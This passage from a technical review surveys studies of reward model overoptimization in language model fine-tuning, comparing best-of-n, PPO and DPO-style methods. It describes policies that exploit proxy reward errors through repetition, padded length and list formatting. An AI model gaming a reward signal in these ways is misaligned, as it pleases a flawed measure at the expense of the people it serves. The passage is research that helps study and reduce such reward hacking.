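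Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The same two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimization took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. This fits with the penalty acting like early stopping, since a strong penalty holds the model at a KL divergence where there is little overoptimization but also less improvement. Unlike the penalty, the ensemble raised the gold reward the model could reach.

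The next table compares the final policy under the variance penalty with the final policies under single reward models, on the same prompts. A figure above 50% means the ensemble policy gave the better response more often, according to the gold reward.

| Proxy size and labels | Best-of-12,500: win rate of the ensemble | PPO: win rate of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million, clean labels | 57.2% | 60.2% |
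| 44 million, 25% noise | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 7 million, 25% noise | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, 25% noise | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The benefit was similar under both methods except with the largest proxies. For those, the team doubled the length of the PPO runs to 6,000 steps because the policy was changing more slowly. None of these figures is a direct comparison of best-of-n with PPO.

The sample answers show that the two methods fail differently. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO model trained against a single reward model named the right one and then repeated several times that it was a major hub. Best-of-n gave a short answer with an invented detail about flights from San Francisco. Best-of-n can return only one of 12,500 samples from the reference policy, which probably don't include a page of repetition. PPO can keep lengthening its answers as long as the reward model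 rewards length. The gold reward falls in both cases, but the same amount of KL divergence produces different mistakes with each method.

Coste and colleagues also report reproducing the main trends of the 2022 study for best-of-n and PPO. They needed label noise to see best-of-n overoptimize clearly, because going beyond a KL divergence of 8.4 nats was impractical. Low validation loss did not predict which reward models would avoid overoptimization. Of their five 44-million-parameter proxies, only the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize.

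### Much larger KL divergences in training

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied ensembles at about the same time and were less optimistic. They trained T5 language models from scratch with five different random seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost identical accuracy on ordinary comparisons. But two models from different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. One reward model's best-of-n winners also got much lower scores from another model if the two had different pretraining seeds than if they shared one.

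"Helping or Herding?" compares the two methods on helpfulness dialogues and Reddit summaries. Its best-of-n experiments used up to 32 draws for the dialogues and 64 for the summaries, or 2.5 and 3.2 nats by the standard formula log n − (n − 1)/n. For reinforcement learning, it trained a separate model at each of several KL penalty strengths until the model had roughly converged. The paper reports that reinforcement learning reached much higher KL divergences than best-of-n, and that in some runs the score from a larger T5 reward model fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles built from different pretraining seeds.

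The summarization results for best-of-n show how much the reward model matters at small budgets. At the 3-billion-parameter size, with the larger T5 model as judge, the winners beat the reference policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with an average single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a pretraining seed and 90% with an ensemble that used different pretraining seeds. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the proxy reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. Evaluating a subset of the experiments with PaLM 2, a model from another family, showed more overoptimization in the trained policies than the T5 judge had.

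Ensembles didn't prevent errors that all the reward models shared. About 8% of the preferred answers in the helpfulness data used a list format, and after training with an ensemble, about half of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. Best-of-n at n = 64 can only increase rare behavior so much, since it makes any response at most 64 times as likely, but training has no such limit.

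Eisenstein and colleagues also object to Coste and colleagues' method of tracing curves by recording KL divergence and reward during a single training run. At any KL divergence in the run, there may be another policy just as close to the reference with a higher reward, which longer training would have found. The objection applies equally to the main runs of Gao and colleagues, whose finding that a penalty raises the proxy reward at a given KL divergence supports it. However, the penalty made no measurable difference to the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so the objection may matter less for overoptimization than for efficiency.

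They state that best-of-n tends to beat reinforcement learning when the KL divergence is low, citing the 2022 study and not their own data.

### Methods that train directly on comparisons

Some training methods have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the tilted policy and solves it for the reward, which gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. It then substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry–Luce loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. IPO and SLiC use the same expression with other loss functions.

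Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy and declined almost immediately. IPO kept the KL divergence lower and overoptimized less than the other two methods.

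Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as their law, and the best-of-n law is a quadratic in d. These data therefore can't show which of the two shapes is right for direct methods. Also, a win rate judged by GPT-4, which can't exceed 100%, isn't the same kind of quantity as a gold reward.

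Their paper doesn't test best-of-n sampling, but it includes a clear example of KL divergence that the training signal doesn't control. Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference policy writes each a third of the time. The data consist of two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the first two responses are equally likely, so a policy that writes the third response 90% of the time and the others 5% each minimizes it. That policy has moved 0.70 nats from the reference policy toward a response that appears nowhere in the data.

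### No direct comparison since 2022

Newer work hasn't filled the gap. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares its own training algorithm with PPO by varying the KL penalty and plotting reward against KL divergence on summaries and dialogues. The two performed about equally, with differences that appear to be mostly noise, but the paper has no best-of-n curve. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with the tilted policy but not with a trained one. In 2024, Amini and colleagues plotted best-of-n and trained models together, and best-of-n did better, which agrees with the rising half of the 2022 result. However, their sentiment task used the same classifier to supply the reward and to evaluate the outputs, so overoptimization couldn't appear.

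None of these studies compares best-of-n with a trained policy at the same KL divergence and continues both past the peak in gold reward. The claim that PPO overoptimizes more slowly per nat therefore rests mainly on Gao and colleagues' InstructGPT experiments, although they also mention similar-looking results with WebGPT's prompts.

### Matching by KL divergence, proxy reward or win rate

To compare the methods at equal strength, an experimenter first has to choose which quantity to hold equal, and the choice can change the answer enormously. In the earlier example, the trained policy's proxy scores rose by 3.24 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 20 nats. The table shows the n at which best-of-n would match that policy, assuming its scores are still Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.

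| Quantity held equal | Trained policy | Matching n |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 20 nats | about 1.3 billion |
| Average proxy reward | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| Win rate, judged by the proxy | 98.9% | about 90 |

Matching by KL divergence gives an absurdly large n because it counts the surplus divergence as optimization. It still makes sense for a developer who worries that training has damaged unrelated abilities, because the surplus is relevant to that concern.

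Matching by average proxy reward ignores the surplus and compares the policies on the quantity both methods increase. Gao and colleagues found the methods most similar on this scale, and it is the best of the three for judging how far to trust a reward model's scores. It works only when both methods use the same reward model, and it ignores how the scores are distributed. Best-of-1,000 returns scores bunched closely around 3.24, while the trained policy in the example sometimes scores 5 and sometimes 1.5, and the reward model's errors may be different at 5.

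That spread is also why the win rate gives a much smaller n. The trained policy loses more often than best-of-1,000 because some of its responses score poorly. The proxy win rate of best-of-n also barely changes at large n, so small errors in measuring it cause large errors in the estimated n.

A win rate judged by people or by a gold reward model, by contrast, measures the result of optimization, so holding it equal would hide the difference the experiment is meant to measure. It also depends on the opponent. Eisenstein and colleagues compared their policies with the reference policy, Rafailov and colleagues with summaries from the dataset, and Coste and colleagues with policies optimized against single reward models, so a 60% win rate in one paper is not directly comparable to 60% in another.

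A developer can choose between the methods without matching their KL divergences by tuning each one, comparing their best gold rewards on fresh prompts, and weighing the compute needed to draw n samples for every response against the one-time compute needed for training.
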